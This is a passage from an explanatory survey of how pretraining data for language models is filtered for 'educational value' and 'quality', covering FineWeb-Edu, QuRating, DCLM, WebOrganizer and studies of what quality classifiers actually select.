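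The scores from the project's best student differed from its labeller's by only 0.73 points. Copying the labeller seems to have added less error than the labeller itself made, although the two figures come from different documents. The reference scores are also weak evidence of human opinion, because one volunteer annotated the documents and half of them were translated FineWeb-Edu pages that kept the scores from FineWeb-Edu's classifier.

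*FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) reports both how well the model's labels match human judgement and how well the student matches those labels. Its filter removes bad lines, such as copyright notices and menus, instead of whole pages. Two people reviewed GPT-4o mini's labels on 726 lines, and their agreement with the labels, corrected for chance, averaged 0.70. They saw the model's label before they gave their own, which probably raised this figure. The student's F1 against GPT-4o mini was 0.81. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues report only how well the student matches the labels.

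### Changing the labeller or the language of the prompt

Su and colleagues kept the 460,000 pages and the classifier design that Hugging Face had used for FineWeb-Edu, but changed the labeller. They had Mixtral 8x22B, which Hugging Face had tried and set aside, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-340B each score the pages' educational value from 0 to 5. They then trained a classifier on each model's scores.

They kept both classifiers and added a third, which recognises text resembling instructions and popular explanations. They ranked every document with each classifier and divided each ranking into 20 bands, each holding about 5% of the documents. A document's final band is the highest of its three, so a high rank from any one classifier puts it in a high band. The top band held 12.6% of all tokens. If the three classifiers had agreed perfectly, it would have held about 5% of the documents. The classifiers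 evidently favoured different pages, though longer documents could explain part of the difference.

Su and colleagues then continued training a partly trained model on text from each of the 20 bands, and used the average results on nine benchmark tasks to group the bands into five levels from "low" to "high". They explain that a classifier's labels don't necessarily match how useful the text is for training.

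The Romanian results show that translating a prompt can matter as much as changing the model. Llama 3.3 missed the reference scores by 1.00 with the English prompt and by 1.48 with the Romanian one. Gemma 3, a smaller model from Google, did slightly better with the Romanian prompt, missing by 0.96 instead of 1.02. With only 100 documents, Gemma's small difference could be chance, but Llama's larger one is less likely to be.

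Negoiță and colleagues chose Gemma 3 and a cut-off of 3.5, which kept about as much text as a rival dataset and so allowed a fair comparison. This cut-off kept 9.2 billion tokens, whereas 3 would have kept 15.2 billion and 4 would have kept 2.7 billion. In a single training run, the resulting corpus improved a model's scores on Romanian versions of MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag.

It also lost most of its preschool and primary-school text, even though the highest point on the scale is for text suited to primary teaching. This may be because the project's separate school-level label records how much education a reader needs to understand the text. A simple advertisement counts as primary-level text by that standard, and the filter is right to drop it.

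### Who is supposed to be learning

Whether a text is educational depends on who is learning from it. The phi-1 team had a novice programmer in mind, and Hugging Face's prompt describes a schoolchild. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) came closer to treating the language model as the learner. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two texts had more educational value, and gave clear explanations, step-by-step reasoning, and questions and answers as examples. They chose some of these features because researchers considered them useful for teaching language models to reason.

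The researchers used pairs because the labeller, GPT-3.5, was better at comparing texts than at grading them. In a small test, they and GPT-3.5 each ranked the same ten documents by writing style. GPT-3.5 put about 40 of the 45 possible pairs in the same order as the researchers when it compared documents two at a time, and about 36 when it gave each document a mark out of ten.

To turn comparisons into scores, Wettig and colleagues trained a student on 250,000 judged pairs. If texts *A* and *B* have scores *s*(*A*) and *s*(*B*), the model assumes that the labeller prefers *B* with probability

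1 / (1 + e^(*s*(*A*) − *s*(*B*))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. The scale therefore has no point at which a text becomes educational. The researchers can use the scores to rank pages, but they have to choose a cut-off on other grounds, such as how much text they need.

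QuRating tested two ways of choosing 30 billion tokens from 260 billion. One took only the top-scoring documents, and the other drew documents at random with weights that favoured high scores. In the weighted draw, a page scoring one standard deviation above another was about 1.65 times as likely to be picked each time. Both methods raised the average over ten tasks to 46.7, from 44.9 for a uniform random choice. As with FineWeb-Edu, the averages were similar but the models had learned different things. The weighted draw beat the uniform choice on every task, while taking only the top-scoring documents gave slightly worse results than the uniform choice on world knowledge and common sense.

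The ratings also had a flaw that Wettig and colleagues call an "educational shortcut". Some pages that taught nothing scored highly because they were about schools or universities. GPT-3.5 agreed with the researchers on more than 97% of test pairs for educational value, but the researchers had picked the texts in those pairs for their clear differences. The high agreement on these easy cases didn't reveal the flaw, which was found by reading the high-scoring pages.

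### A boundary from school standards

Li and colleagues filtered FineWeb-Edu for elementary-school text, setting the limit at the end of fifth grade, when American pupils are about 11. They first discarded pages where more than 5% of the words are typically learned after the age of 12. They then ran classifiers, and afterward removed pages with algebraic notation or terms typical of later grades. The final corpus has 88 billion tokens.

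LittleLearner is a model trained on FineWeb-Edu with extra filtering, and a control model was trained on FineWeb-Edu without it. Asked about Schrödinger's cat, LittleLearner answered that it is a cat with two faces, while the control model correctly described it as a 1935 thought experiment in quantum mechanics. Hugging Face had asked for grade-school teaching value in its scoring prompt, but the control model's answer shows that FineWeb-Edu includes material well beyond that level.

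School standards provide texts already labeled by grade, which give this filter a source of correct answers independent of any language model. FineWeb-Edu had no such source. Li and colleagues also searched the corpus for 126 phrases from later grades and found them in only 0.09% of passages.

However, the standards measure only the grade level of a page, and a dull or muddled text can still be at fifth-grade level. Levels for children also don't correspond exactly to levels for models. LittleLearner, for example, was better at dividing by multi-digit numbers than by single-digit numbers, although children learn to divide by single-digit numbers first.

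*Nemotron-H* (2025) describes NVIDIA classifiers that rate educational content from 0 to 3, then separately label the highly educational documents with one of five levels, from elementary to graduate school. Giving more weight to high-school and undergraduate material helped most. This is unsurprising if the language model will be tested on academic exams, and it suggests that the grade-school limit in Hugging Face's prompt poorly describes what such a model needs.

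### Which filters are in use in 2026

FineWeb-Edu is still a common starting point and a standard comparison. Li and colleagues built on it in August 2026. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of German text, reuses FineWeb-Edu's prompt and cut-off of 3 with a newer Llama model as the labeller.

NVIDIA has used its version for much larger models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) divides web text into groups that follow the quality levels of Su and colleagues. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses the same group names, and filtered or synthetic web text makes up about 49% of the roughly 15 trillion tokens in its first phase of training. The names describe text only as "medium" or "high" quality and leave out the word "educational", although two of the three original classifiers were trained on labels for educational value.

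Su and colleagues used the FineWeb-Edu classifier as a measure when they compared two programs for extracting text from web pages. They counted the "high-quality" tokens each program produced, meaning tokens in pages that scored at least 3, and found that one program produced 28.6% more. Any bias in the classifier, such as its preference for certain topics, would affect the choice of program.

A successor to QuRating keeps its pairwise method for education. LittleLearner is a research tool and is not presented as a general-purpose filter. Idahl and colleagues have labeled more than three billion documents with propella-1, their system of 18 separate properties, and anyone can download the labels. They had not yet tested whether filtering with these labels produces better models.

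### One score or many

Idahl and colleagues argue that a single score combines qualities that developers may want to treat separately. For example, a carefully reasoned legal analysis can make a poor lesson, and a page with a good lesson can contain heavy advertising. They labelled 10,000 documents from each of NVIDIA's five quality levels and found that even the "high" level included marketing pages, incomplete documents and pages with little information.

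*Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for splitting "educational" into separate qualities. It used GPT-4.1 mini to compare pairs of pages on six criteria, including factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure, and trained a student model to score 322 million pages from a version of FineWeb-Edu. No criterion correlated above 0.33 with the FineWeb-Edu score, and all six together accounted for about 23% of its variation. These figures probably understate the relationship, because every page had already passed the FineWeb-Edu filter and so the scores covered only a narrow range.

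The criteria were also only weakly related. Garrod and colleagues kept only pages that scored above the median for accuracy, engagement and structure. 16.1% qualified, compared with the 12.5% expected if the three were unrelated and 50% if they always went together. An accurate page is thus only slightly more likely than usual to be engaging and well organised, at least in the labeller's opinion. A single "educational" score has to trade these qualities off against each other, using weights that nobody chose.

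With several scores, developers have to choose how to combine them, which is hard. Garrod and colleagues trained a model on the pages that passed their rule, and it averaged 39.0% over nine benchmarks, against 38.1% for FineWeb-Edu. They had also mistakenly produced a corpus with a stricter threshold for structure and looser ones for accuracy and engagement, and a model trained on that corpus averaged 39.6%. Each figure comes from one training run, so the differences may not hold up, but the researchers had no principle that would have led them to the better combination.

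Testing every combination of cut-offs isn't feasible. Five possible cut-offs on each of six scores give 15,625 filters, while Penedo and colleagues trained a little over 70 models to settle all of FineWeb's design choices. Each score also needs its own instruction, labels, student model and check against something other than the labeller. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) gives a labeller separate scales for quality, advertising and educational value, but each scale still runs from 0 to 5 and relies on phrases such as "outstanding educational value".

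Separate attributes are still an improvement, because some are much easier to check than "educational". Teachers have graded texts by reading level for decades, and a fact-checker can test a page for accuracy. Scoring these attributes separately also lets two developers see exactly where they disagree. But the original difficulty remains, because "educational value" is still one of propella-1's 18 properties, and Idahl and colleagues tested their labels for it against the judgements of another language model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

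## "Quality": resemblance to chosen examples

A "quality" filter built on a reference set has no written criterion, unlike the FineWeb-Edu filter. The classifier scores a web page only on its resemblance to the chosen documents, so readers have to infer what "quality" means in such a corpus from the reference set.

### Pages that Reddit users had linked to

The best-known early example is OpenAI's filter for GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020). Its classifier was trained with Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages as the good examples and unfiltered Common Crawl pages as the bad ones. It was a logistic regression on word counts, so it ignored word order. A reference set like this also reflects the social backgrounds of the people who wrote and shared its pages.

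The filter had no fixed cut-off. For each page with score *s*, the team drew a random number from a Pareto distribution and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 − *s*. With their settings, the chance of keeping a page works out as

(2 − *s*)⁻⁹.

The filter always kept a page with a perfect score. A page scoring 0.9 had a 42% chance of being kept, one scoring 0.5 had a 2.6% chance, and one scoring 0 had a 1 in 512 chance. The team wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also some that looked unlike the reference set. Filtering and deduplication reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%.

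The training data also included the reference documents. Filtered crawl pages made up 60% of the mix, and most of the rest was Wikipedia, books and an expanded collection of pages linked from Reddit. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered crawl.

### A chatbot and a Reddit forum as the reference set

Four years later, *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared reference sets systematically. DCLM is a testbed in which researchers change the data, keep the training recipe fixed, and test the resulting models on up to 53 tasks.

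The best filter in DataComp-LM was a fastText classifier that looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Half of its 200,000 good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers that consists largely of GPT-4 output. The other half came from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. DataComp-LM paired each question with its most upvoted answer and required that answer to have a score of at least 5. The bad examples were random web pages that had already passed some rule-based filters. DataComp-LM kept the 10% of pages that the classifier scored highest.

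Models with 7 billion parameters were trained on the pages selected using each reference set. The core score is an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. On MMLU, guessing scores 25%.

| Reference set | Core score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Approximation of GPT-3's set | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0 |

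The developers chose chatbot answers and forum posts, which few people would call better writing than Wikipedia, because of results like these. The choice also affects the mix of topics in the kept set. After the team filtered the crawl this way, adding traditional "high-quality" sources such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers lowered a smaller model's core score from 31.1 to 29.9. The same sources raised scores for three less strictly filtered corpora.

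Human judgement was also a poor guide to which filter would work. Li, Fang and colleagues asked 16 graduate students and professors in AI to mark 499 random pages as good or bad for training a language model. Three people read each page, and they agreed 71% of the time on average. In the sample answers given to these readers, a recipe for mushroom noodles and a clumsy article about travel guides counted as good, and a page of dial-in details for a prayer line counted as bad.

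One filter used a language model to judge whether each page was suitable for training. It ranked a page the annotators liked above one they disliked about 82% of the time, but a model trained on its selection had a core score of only about 28.5. The best and worst fastText filters both matched the annotators about 73% of the time, and several fastText filters led to core scores above 31. The annotators had a list of the test tasks and were guessing what would be useful. The experiment therefore shows that people are bad at predicting benchmark gains, which doesn't mean they can't recognise a well-written page.

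Reference-set filters have since spread beyond English. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes FineWeb2-HQ, a project that used an approach similar to DCLM's and trained a separate classifier for each of 20 languages.

### What an ideal classifier would score

It's natural to assume that these filters find the web pages most like the reference set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *The data-quality illusion*, show that this is wrong even for a perfect classifier. (The team, at Apple, later retitled the paper *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*.)

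Suppose that developers train a classifier on equal numbers of documents from the reference set and the crawl. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of drawing document *x* from the reference set, and *q*(*x*) the probability of drawing it from the crawl. When *x* turns up in the training examples, the chance that it came from the reference set is

*s*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / (*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*)).

This is the best possible score for *x*. Now let *r* = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), the number of times likelier the document is in the reference set than in the crawl. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by *q*(*x*) gives

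*s* = *r* / (1 + *r*).

The score rises whenever *r* rises, so ranking pages by score gives the same order as ranking them by *r*. If the developers used *m* crawl documents for every reference document, the score would be *r*/(*m* + *r*), which changes the scores but not the order.

Take two documents with made-up probabilities.

| Document | Probability in reference set | Probability in crawl | *r* | Score |
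|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.67 |
| *y* | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.91 |

Document *y* ranks higher because it is rare in the crawl, even though it is only half as typical of the reference set. A page can therefore get a high score by being unlike ordinary web text, as long as it somewhat resembles the reference set.

The kept set can therefore look quite different from the reference set. A cut-off of 0.8 removes every copy of *x*, even though *x* is twice as common as *y* in the reference set. With a cut-off of 0.6, both pass and the filter doesn't change their ratio, so the kept set has ten copies of *x* for every *y*, as the crawl does, rather than the reference set's two.

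The score also depends on what else is on the web. If *y* became as common in the crawl as in the reference set, *r* would fall to 1 and a retrained classifier would give it 0.5, even if the document and the reference set stayed the same. The harbour pilot's page on tides could lose "quality" because thousands of other people had started explaining tides. Developers also change which web pages serve as the comparison. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi et al., 2025) applied the DCLM method to NVIDIA's web corpus, keeping DCLM's good examples but retraining the classifier with pages from NVIDIA's corpus as the bad ones.

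### Better test scores, worse resemblance

Real classifiers are far from perfect, so Nait Saada and colleagues also tested what happens in practice. They embedded documents from a public 32-trillion-token web corpus and trained a logistic regression for each of several reference sets:

- OpenOrca, 3 million answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5
- a combination of OpenHermes and ELI5, as in DCLM
- KnowledgePile, a million scientific papers and blog posts
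- OpenWebMath, 6.3 million pages of mathematics
- about 2,250 questions from ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science test

For each one, they kept various fractions of the corpus and trained models with 350 million parameters. They always kept enough text that no model trained on the same text twice.

Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, except with OpenWebMath, where accuracy dipped at the strictest setting, probably because the pages had become too specialised. ARC-Easy itself was the best reference set for ARC-Easy.

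The researchers then measured each model's loss on its own reference set. Loss is the average of −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. If stricter filtering brought the training data closer to the reference set, loss on that set should have kept falling. It did for ARC-Easy, but for the other four sets it fell at first and then rose as filtering became stricter. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

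For a model that has learned its training data perfectly, this loss is the entropy of the reference set plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the kept set is from the reference set. The entropy is fixed, so a rising loss means that the two sets are moving apart. Models this small don't learn their data perfectly, so the link is only approximate here, but the result is what one would expect from the formula for *r*.

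To explain the benchmark scores, Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile into ten parts by classifier score. As they filtered the web corpus more strictly, their models got steadily better at predicting the top-scoring part of KnowledgePile and much worse at predicting the bottom part. So the filter in effect also filters the reference set, favoring the documents least like ordinary web pages. In KnowledgePile, these were also the closest to the ARC-Easy questions. Fine-tuning a larger model on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved its ARC-Easy results, but fine-tuning on the whole set didn't.

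A comparison with importance sampling supports this explanation. This method is designed to draw web pages in the same proportions as the reference set, so in the example above *x* would appear twice as often as *y*. With OpenOrca as the reference set, importance sampling produced models that predicted OpenOrca better but did worse on the benchmark than models trained on classifier-filtered text. With ARC-Easy as the reference set, importance sampling did better on both measures. Close resemblance therefore helps when developers want a model to do well on the reference material, but the classifier's distortion seems to help when the reference set is only a stand-in for good text.

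### Filtering a second time

The revised paper gives more prominence to an experiment in which the researchers applied the filter twice. They first used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web corpus. They then trained a second classifier with this selection as its reference set and kept the top 1% of pages. A model trained on those pages reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained directly on the new reference set. That reference set was large enough to train on without repetition, so a shortage of text can't explain the gap.

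Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtered web text can beat the reference set it came from, which would make expensive efforts to collect more "high-quality" text look less worthwhile. But the reference set in their experiment was itself a fifth of a web crawl, so the result doesn't show that filtered pages would beat an unlimited supply of real OpenOrca documents. The two models also trained on selections of very different strictness, and a single pass that kept the top 1% might have produced much of the same gain.

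### The classifier that liked short documents

An appendix to the paper shows how a reference set can introduce an unintended criterion. OpenOrca documents are shorter than typical pages in the web corpus, so the classifier learned to give short pages higher scores. A classifier trained with KnowledgePile did not have this bias.

This sort of error follows from the formula. Any feature that is more common in the reference set than in the crawl raises *r*, whether or not it is related to what the developers admired about the documents. They may have picked OpenOrca for its clear answers, but the training labels do not distinguish clarity from brevity.

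The researchers tried to correct the bias, but the paper gives two accounts of how. According to the text, they retrained with only the longer OpenOrca documents, those of at least 500 or 700 tokens. According to a figure caption, changing the reference set alone wasn't enough, and the correction succeeded because they matched the length of the web examples to that of the reference documents. Such a fix works only for biases that someone has noticed. Length is easy to measure, but a preference for a certain tone or layout would be much harder to find and match.

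### A test of quality that the filters fail

Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a definition of quality that doesn't depend on any reference set. They call it data-conditioning. Let *L*(*A*, *B*) be the loss on dataset *B* of a model trained on dataset *A*, with the same amount of training throughout. Then *A* is better conditioned than *B* if

*L*(*A*, *B*) ≤ *L*(*B*, *B*).

A model trained on the clean text predicts the dirty text at least as well as a model trained on the dirty text itself. This is possible because real training is limited, and a model may learn the language faster from clean examples and then apply what it has learned to messy ones. With perfect training, no model could predict the dirty text better than one that had learned everything there was to learn from it.

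To see whether such cases exist, the researchers made a series of increasingly damaged datasets from a web corpus by shuffling the tokens in a random share of the documents. Models trained on the cleaner versions mostly outperformed models trained on the dirtier ones, even on the dirtier text. The main exception was training on text with no shuffling. Apart from this exception, the order of the datasets by loss matched their intuitive order of quality.

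They then repeated the test with datasets selected by classifier score, using OpenOrca as the reference set, and the pattern disappeared. When they split the corpus into separate bands by score, no overall order emerged. Models trained on pages with middling scores predicted the top 5% of pages better than models trained on those top pages, perhaps because the middle bands are more varied.

The likely reason is that high-scoring and low-scoring pages differ in style and subject as well as cleanliness. A model trained on tidy question-and-answer text learns little about how people write product listings or forum arguments, so it predicts them badly. Shuffling damages the text without changing its style or subject.

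The failure is evidence against treating the score as a position on a single scale from bad text to good, but it doesn't mean that the kept pages are bad. The test is demanding. A collection of excellent chemistry textbooks would probably fail it against a collection of sloppy court reports, because a model learns little legal vocabulary from chemistry. As the paper's later title suggests, Nait Saada and colleagues think these filters are mainly useful for removing bad pages in bulk, and they advise against using them to find a tiny "golden" subset.

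### Quality as whatever raises benchmark scores

Developers can reasonably reply that they want to build capable models, so "quality" need only mean "improves benchmark results". It then doesn't matter if the kept set fails to resemble OpenOrca, or if the classifier gives short pages higher scores, as long as the model improves. Unlike a definition based on the classifier's own score, this definition also allows a classifier to be wrong.

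Much current practice follows this definition. *MiniCPM4* (2025), on a family of small models, describes choosing reference documents on the hypothesis that text that improves a trained model will also make good examples for a classifier. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes choosing between classifiers mainly by training models on the data they select. The Beam developers also used checks that needed less compute, including a small set of hand-picked pages clearly labelled good or bad, and these ranked the classifiers in the same order as the trained models did. Human judgement may therefore predict benchmark gains better on pages chosen to be clear and revealing than it did on DCLM's random pages.

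If quality means benchmark gain, however, whoever picks the benchmarks defines quality. Mizrahi and colleagues show how much this choice matters by using benchmarks as the reference set. They embedded practice questions from the benchmarks along with 10 million web pages, ranked the pages by similarity to each question, and scored each page by its best rank for any question. They then trained a fastText classifier to recognise the top-scoring tenth and used it to filter the full corpus. The table gives results for 7-billion-parameter models with different target benchmarks. TriviaQA is a test of factual knowledge.

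| Benchmark used to choose pages | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

The pages in the first row produce the best model as measured by HellaSwag, but that model barely beats guessing on MMLU. A claim that a corpus is "high quality" in this sense is therefore incomplete unless the developer specifies the test.

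Targeting many benchmarks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With longer training, the model whose data targeted all ten tests scored 66.5 on them, compared with 64.8 for the model trained on DCLM's filtered data. But it scored 44.2 on 39 other benchmarks, below the DCLM model's 46.3. A model whose data targeted those 39 scored 46.4 on them. Mizrahi and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

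Different sets of pages can also produce similar benchmark gains. The filter that targeted the 39 tests and DCLM's filter led to nearly equal results on both groups of benchmarks, but they shared only 32% of their top pages. All three filters shared just 19%. If two largely different collections are equally good, it makes little sense to ask whether a single page is one of the "high-quality" ones. A reference set can work well without looking admirable. In one comparison, pages chosen to resemble a set of school-style mathematics problems gave an average of 60.4 on the ten tests. Pages chosen to resemble DCLM's own reference set gave 60.2, and those chosen to resemble Wikipedia gave 55.9, about the same as no filter.

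Mizrahi and colleagues estimate that the best share of the corpus to keep also depends on the size of the model and the length of training, rising from 3% for a small training run of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to 30% for one a thousand times larger. Nait Saada and colleagues looked for the same trend in classifier filters and found no clear one after allowing for noise. They suspect the results differ because the other team's estimate relies on extrapolation.

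Mohri and colleagues, who found that unfiltered text eventually beats DCLM's filter, also added web documents with the words in random order to a small training corpus. The scrambled documents harmed a small model. But a model with 330 million parameters that trained for long enough predicted normal text better with most of these additions than without them, perhaps because even a scrambled page shows which words tend to occur together. They measured loss, not benchmark accuracy. Still, if "quality" means usefulness for training, whether a scrambled page has it would depend on the model being trained.

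A filter may also raise benchmark scores by letting in test questions. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a set of French and English models, describes an experiment in which the developers hid benchmark questions in a web corpus and scored everything with several quality classifiers. DCLM's classifier put every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, in its top 5%. This is unsurprising, because it was trained on questions with answers. Keeping only that top 5% makes a leaked question about 20 times as common in the training data. So far there is little sign that leaks explain DCLM's results. When Li, Fang and colleagues removed the MMLU questions they could find in their corpus and trained again, the MMLU score rose from 51.8 to 52.7. However, they searched for exact wording and would have missed paraphrases.

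Benchmark gain is still a better basis for choosing a filter than resemblance to documents that someone admired, because developers can check it and can change the benchmarks if they prove too narrow. But the ten tests in the table's average all ask for a choice between options or a very short answer, so under this definition excellent prose counts as high quality only if it helps a model give such answers.

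## Topic, format and style in quality scores

A filter gives each page a single number, whether it starts from a scoring prompt or a reference set. Separating a page's topic, format and style helps show what raises that number. The topic of the harbour pilot's page is tides, and its format is an explanation rather than an advertisement for boat trips. Its style may be first person, with jokes about his old tug, or the flat third person of an encyclopedia. An "educational" filter could favour or reject the page because of any of these features, but none of them determines whether a reader would learn how tides work.

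### Sorting the web into classes

WebOrganizer labels web pages by topic and format. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) defined 24 topics, such as health or sports, and 24 formats, such as product page, tutorial or academic writing. They revised the definitions after seeing how a large Llama model applied them, then trained small classifiers on the model's labels and used them to label a 200-billion-token corpus from Common Crawl. On pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, the small classifiers agreed with it about 92 to 94% of the time. Topic and format were nearly independent, so knowing that a page is about health does little to help predict whether it is a blog post or a news article.

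The team also scored the corpus with two quality classifiers, FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's, and kept the 30 billion tokens that each scored highest. Both filters greatly changed the mix of pages.

| Class | Whole corpus | FineWeb-Edu's filter | DCLM's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Topic: health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Topic: home and hobbies | 5.9% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
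| Topic: entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Format: knowledge article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Format: academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Format: comment section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Format: product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |

FineWeb-Edu's filter roughly quadrupled the share of history and cut sports to a fifth of its former share. DCLM's filter tripled the share of question-and-answer forums, as one would expect from a classifier trained partly on r/ExplainLikeImFive.

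### Copying the mix without the scores

A filter may help mostly through these shifts in the mix of classes, with its choice of pages within each class mattering little. Wettig and colleagues tested this by copying each filter's mix and ignoring its scores. FineWeb-Edu's selection was 15.8% science and technology, for example, so they gave their copy the same share but drew those pages at random. They trained models with about a billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each and compared them on nine benchmarks, including MMLU.

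| Training text | FineWeb-Edu: average | FineWeb-Edu: MMLU | DCLM: average | DCLM: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered corpus | 51.6 | 30.3 | 51.6 | 30.3 |
| Copy of the filter's topics | 52.4 | 32.5 | 51.8 | 31.5 |
| Copy of its formats | 52.5 | 32.8 | 52.0 | 31.4 |
| Copy of both | 53.8 | 33.2 | 52.8 | 32.0 |
| The filter's own selection | 54.2 | 34.3 | 55.1 | 33.4 |

FineWeb-Edu's filter raised the average score by 2.6 points, and copying its mix of topics and formats raised it by 2.2. The team reports that the copy recovered 84% of the filter's average gain and 73% of its MMLU gain. For DCLM's filter, the copy recovered 35% of the average gain and 56% of the MMLU gain, so DCLM's classifier seems to depend more than FineWeb-Edu's on which pages it picks within each topic and format.

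The percentages are less precise than they look because the gains are small. If the average for the FineWeb-Edu copy had been half a point lower, the recovered share would have been about 65% instead of 84%.

The 84% describes where the benchmark gain came from, not how much of the score depends on topic and format. A panel of excellent teachers would also keep more science pages than celebrity gossip, and copying the panel's mix of topics and formats might also recover much of the gain from its choices. The experiment can't show how the classifier ranks two history articles, or whether it ranks them sensibly.

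Perplexity measurements also suggest that the classifier is selective within classes. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity of 12 corresponds to the average uncertainty of a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. On held-out pages from the unfiltered corpus, the model trained on unfiltered text had a perplexity of 12.1. Perplexity was 12.9 for the model trained on a copy of FineWeb-Edu's mix of classes and 14.7 for the model trained on FineWeb-Edu's own selection. Selection within each class therefore moved the training text much further from ordinary web pages than changing the mix did, but added only 0.4 points to the benchmark average.

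Selection within classes can add more than that. When Wettig and colleagues used a different mix, tuned to two of the benchmarks, random pages gave an average benchmark score of 54.6 and FineWeb-Edu's highest-scoring pages gave 56.2, a gain of 1.6 points. The 84% therefore applies to one particular mix and shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the classifier.

WebOrganizer's format classes also do not fully separate genre from writing style. It defines a knowledge article partly by its "objective and neutral style", so some of the apparent effect of format in the experiment may be due to style.

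### A benchmark that filtering made worse

The model trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection scored 56.0 on HellaSwag, a test about everyday scenes, while the unfiltered baseline scored 57.5. Hugging Face had seen a similar drop with strict cut-offs, and WebOrganizer's classes may explain why.

To find a better mix, Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on random mixes of topics and another 512 on random mixes of formats. They used the results to predict which mixes would give the lowest loss on the correct answers to MMLU and HellaSwag. The predicted mixes differed greatly between the two tests. For MMLU, the topic mix was 26% science and technology. For HellaSwag, the format mix was 20% tutorials and the topic mix was 17% home and hobbies, which FineWeb-Edu's filter had cut by half.

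The team then set the mix explicitly, as a compromise between the two tests, and used the FineWeb-Edu scores only to choose pages within each class. The HellaSwag score rose from 56.0 to 62.5, and the MMLU score hardly changed. Part of the HellaSwag gain was expected, since the mix was tuned partly for that test. But the score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense that was not used in the tuning, also rose, from 69.9 to 73.3.

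When developers fix each class's share of the dataset, the cut-off score varies from class to class. A tutorial on hanging a door can be included with a score that would exclude a history article. "Educational" then no longer corresponds to any single score, and which documents are kept depends partly on how many tutorials the developers want.

Genre also seems to affect what a model learns. *Register Always Matters* (2025) describes models trained on text from different registers, the linguists' term for varieties of language such as news or narrative. How-to text worked well for physical reasoning and sentence completion but left models barely above chance on world knowledge. Narrative helped models answer questions about social interaction, but they did poorly on science. News gave poor results overall, while opinion writing, such as reviews and blogs, was very helpful. FineWeb-Edu's filter,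 however, cuts user reviews to about a tenth of their former share.

### Pages rewritten in Wikipedia's style

Pages in different WebOrganizer classes differ in content as well as style, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of style. The Wikipedia test by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz comes closer because it changes the style of individual pages. Three "educational" classifiers all gave the rewritten pages higher scores. The instructions required the rewriting model, Qwen 2.5 72B, to keep every fact, date and name, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length.

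The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose the least of the three, from 1.19 to 1.49. In a second sample, with 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, average scores rose in every area, so the effect doesn't depend on a few unusual subjects.

The rewriting turned a rejection by this classifier into an acceptance for about 7% of documents according to the paper's abstract, or 6% according to its body. Either figure is substantial, given that FineWeb-Edu kept only 8% of FineWeb's text.

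The effect varied across three examples in the paper. The score of a review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it rose from 0.52 to 2.76 after the rewriting changed "I" to "the user" and added a heading. FineWeb-Edu rounds its scores, so the new version would have passed the cut-off of 3. The score of a blogger's invitation to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, although the poem stayed the same. A page describing a classroom worksheet on binary code scored 4.17 before the rewriting and 4.15 after. That page tells teachers what the worksheet contains but doesn't explain binary code, so it looks like another case of QuRating's "educational shortcut".

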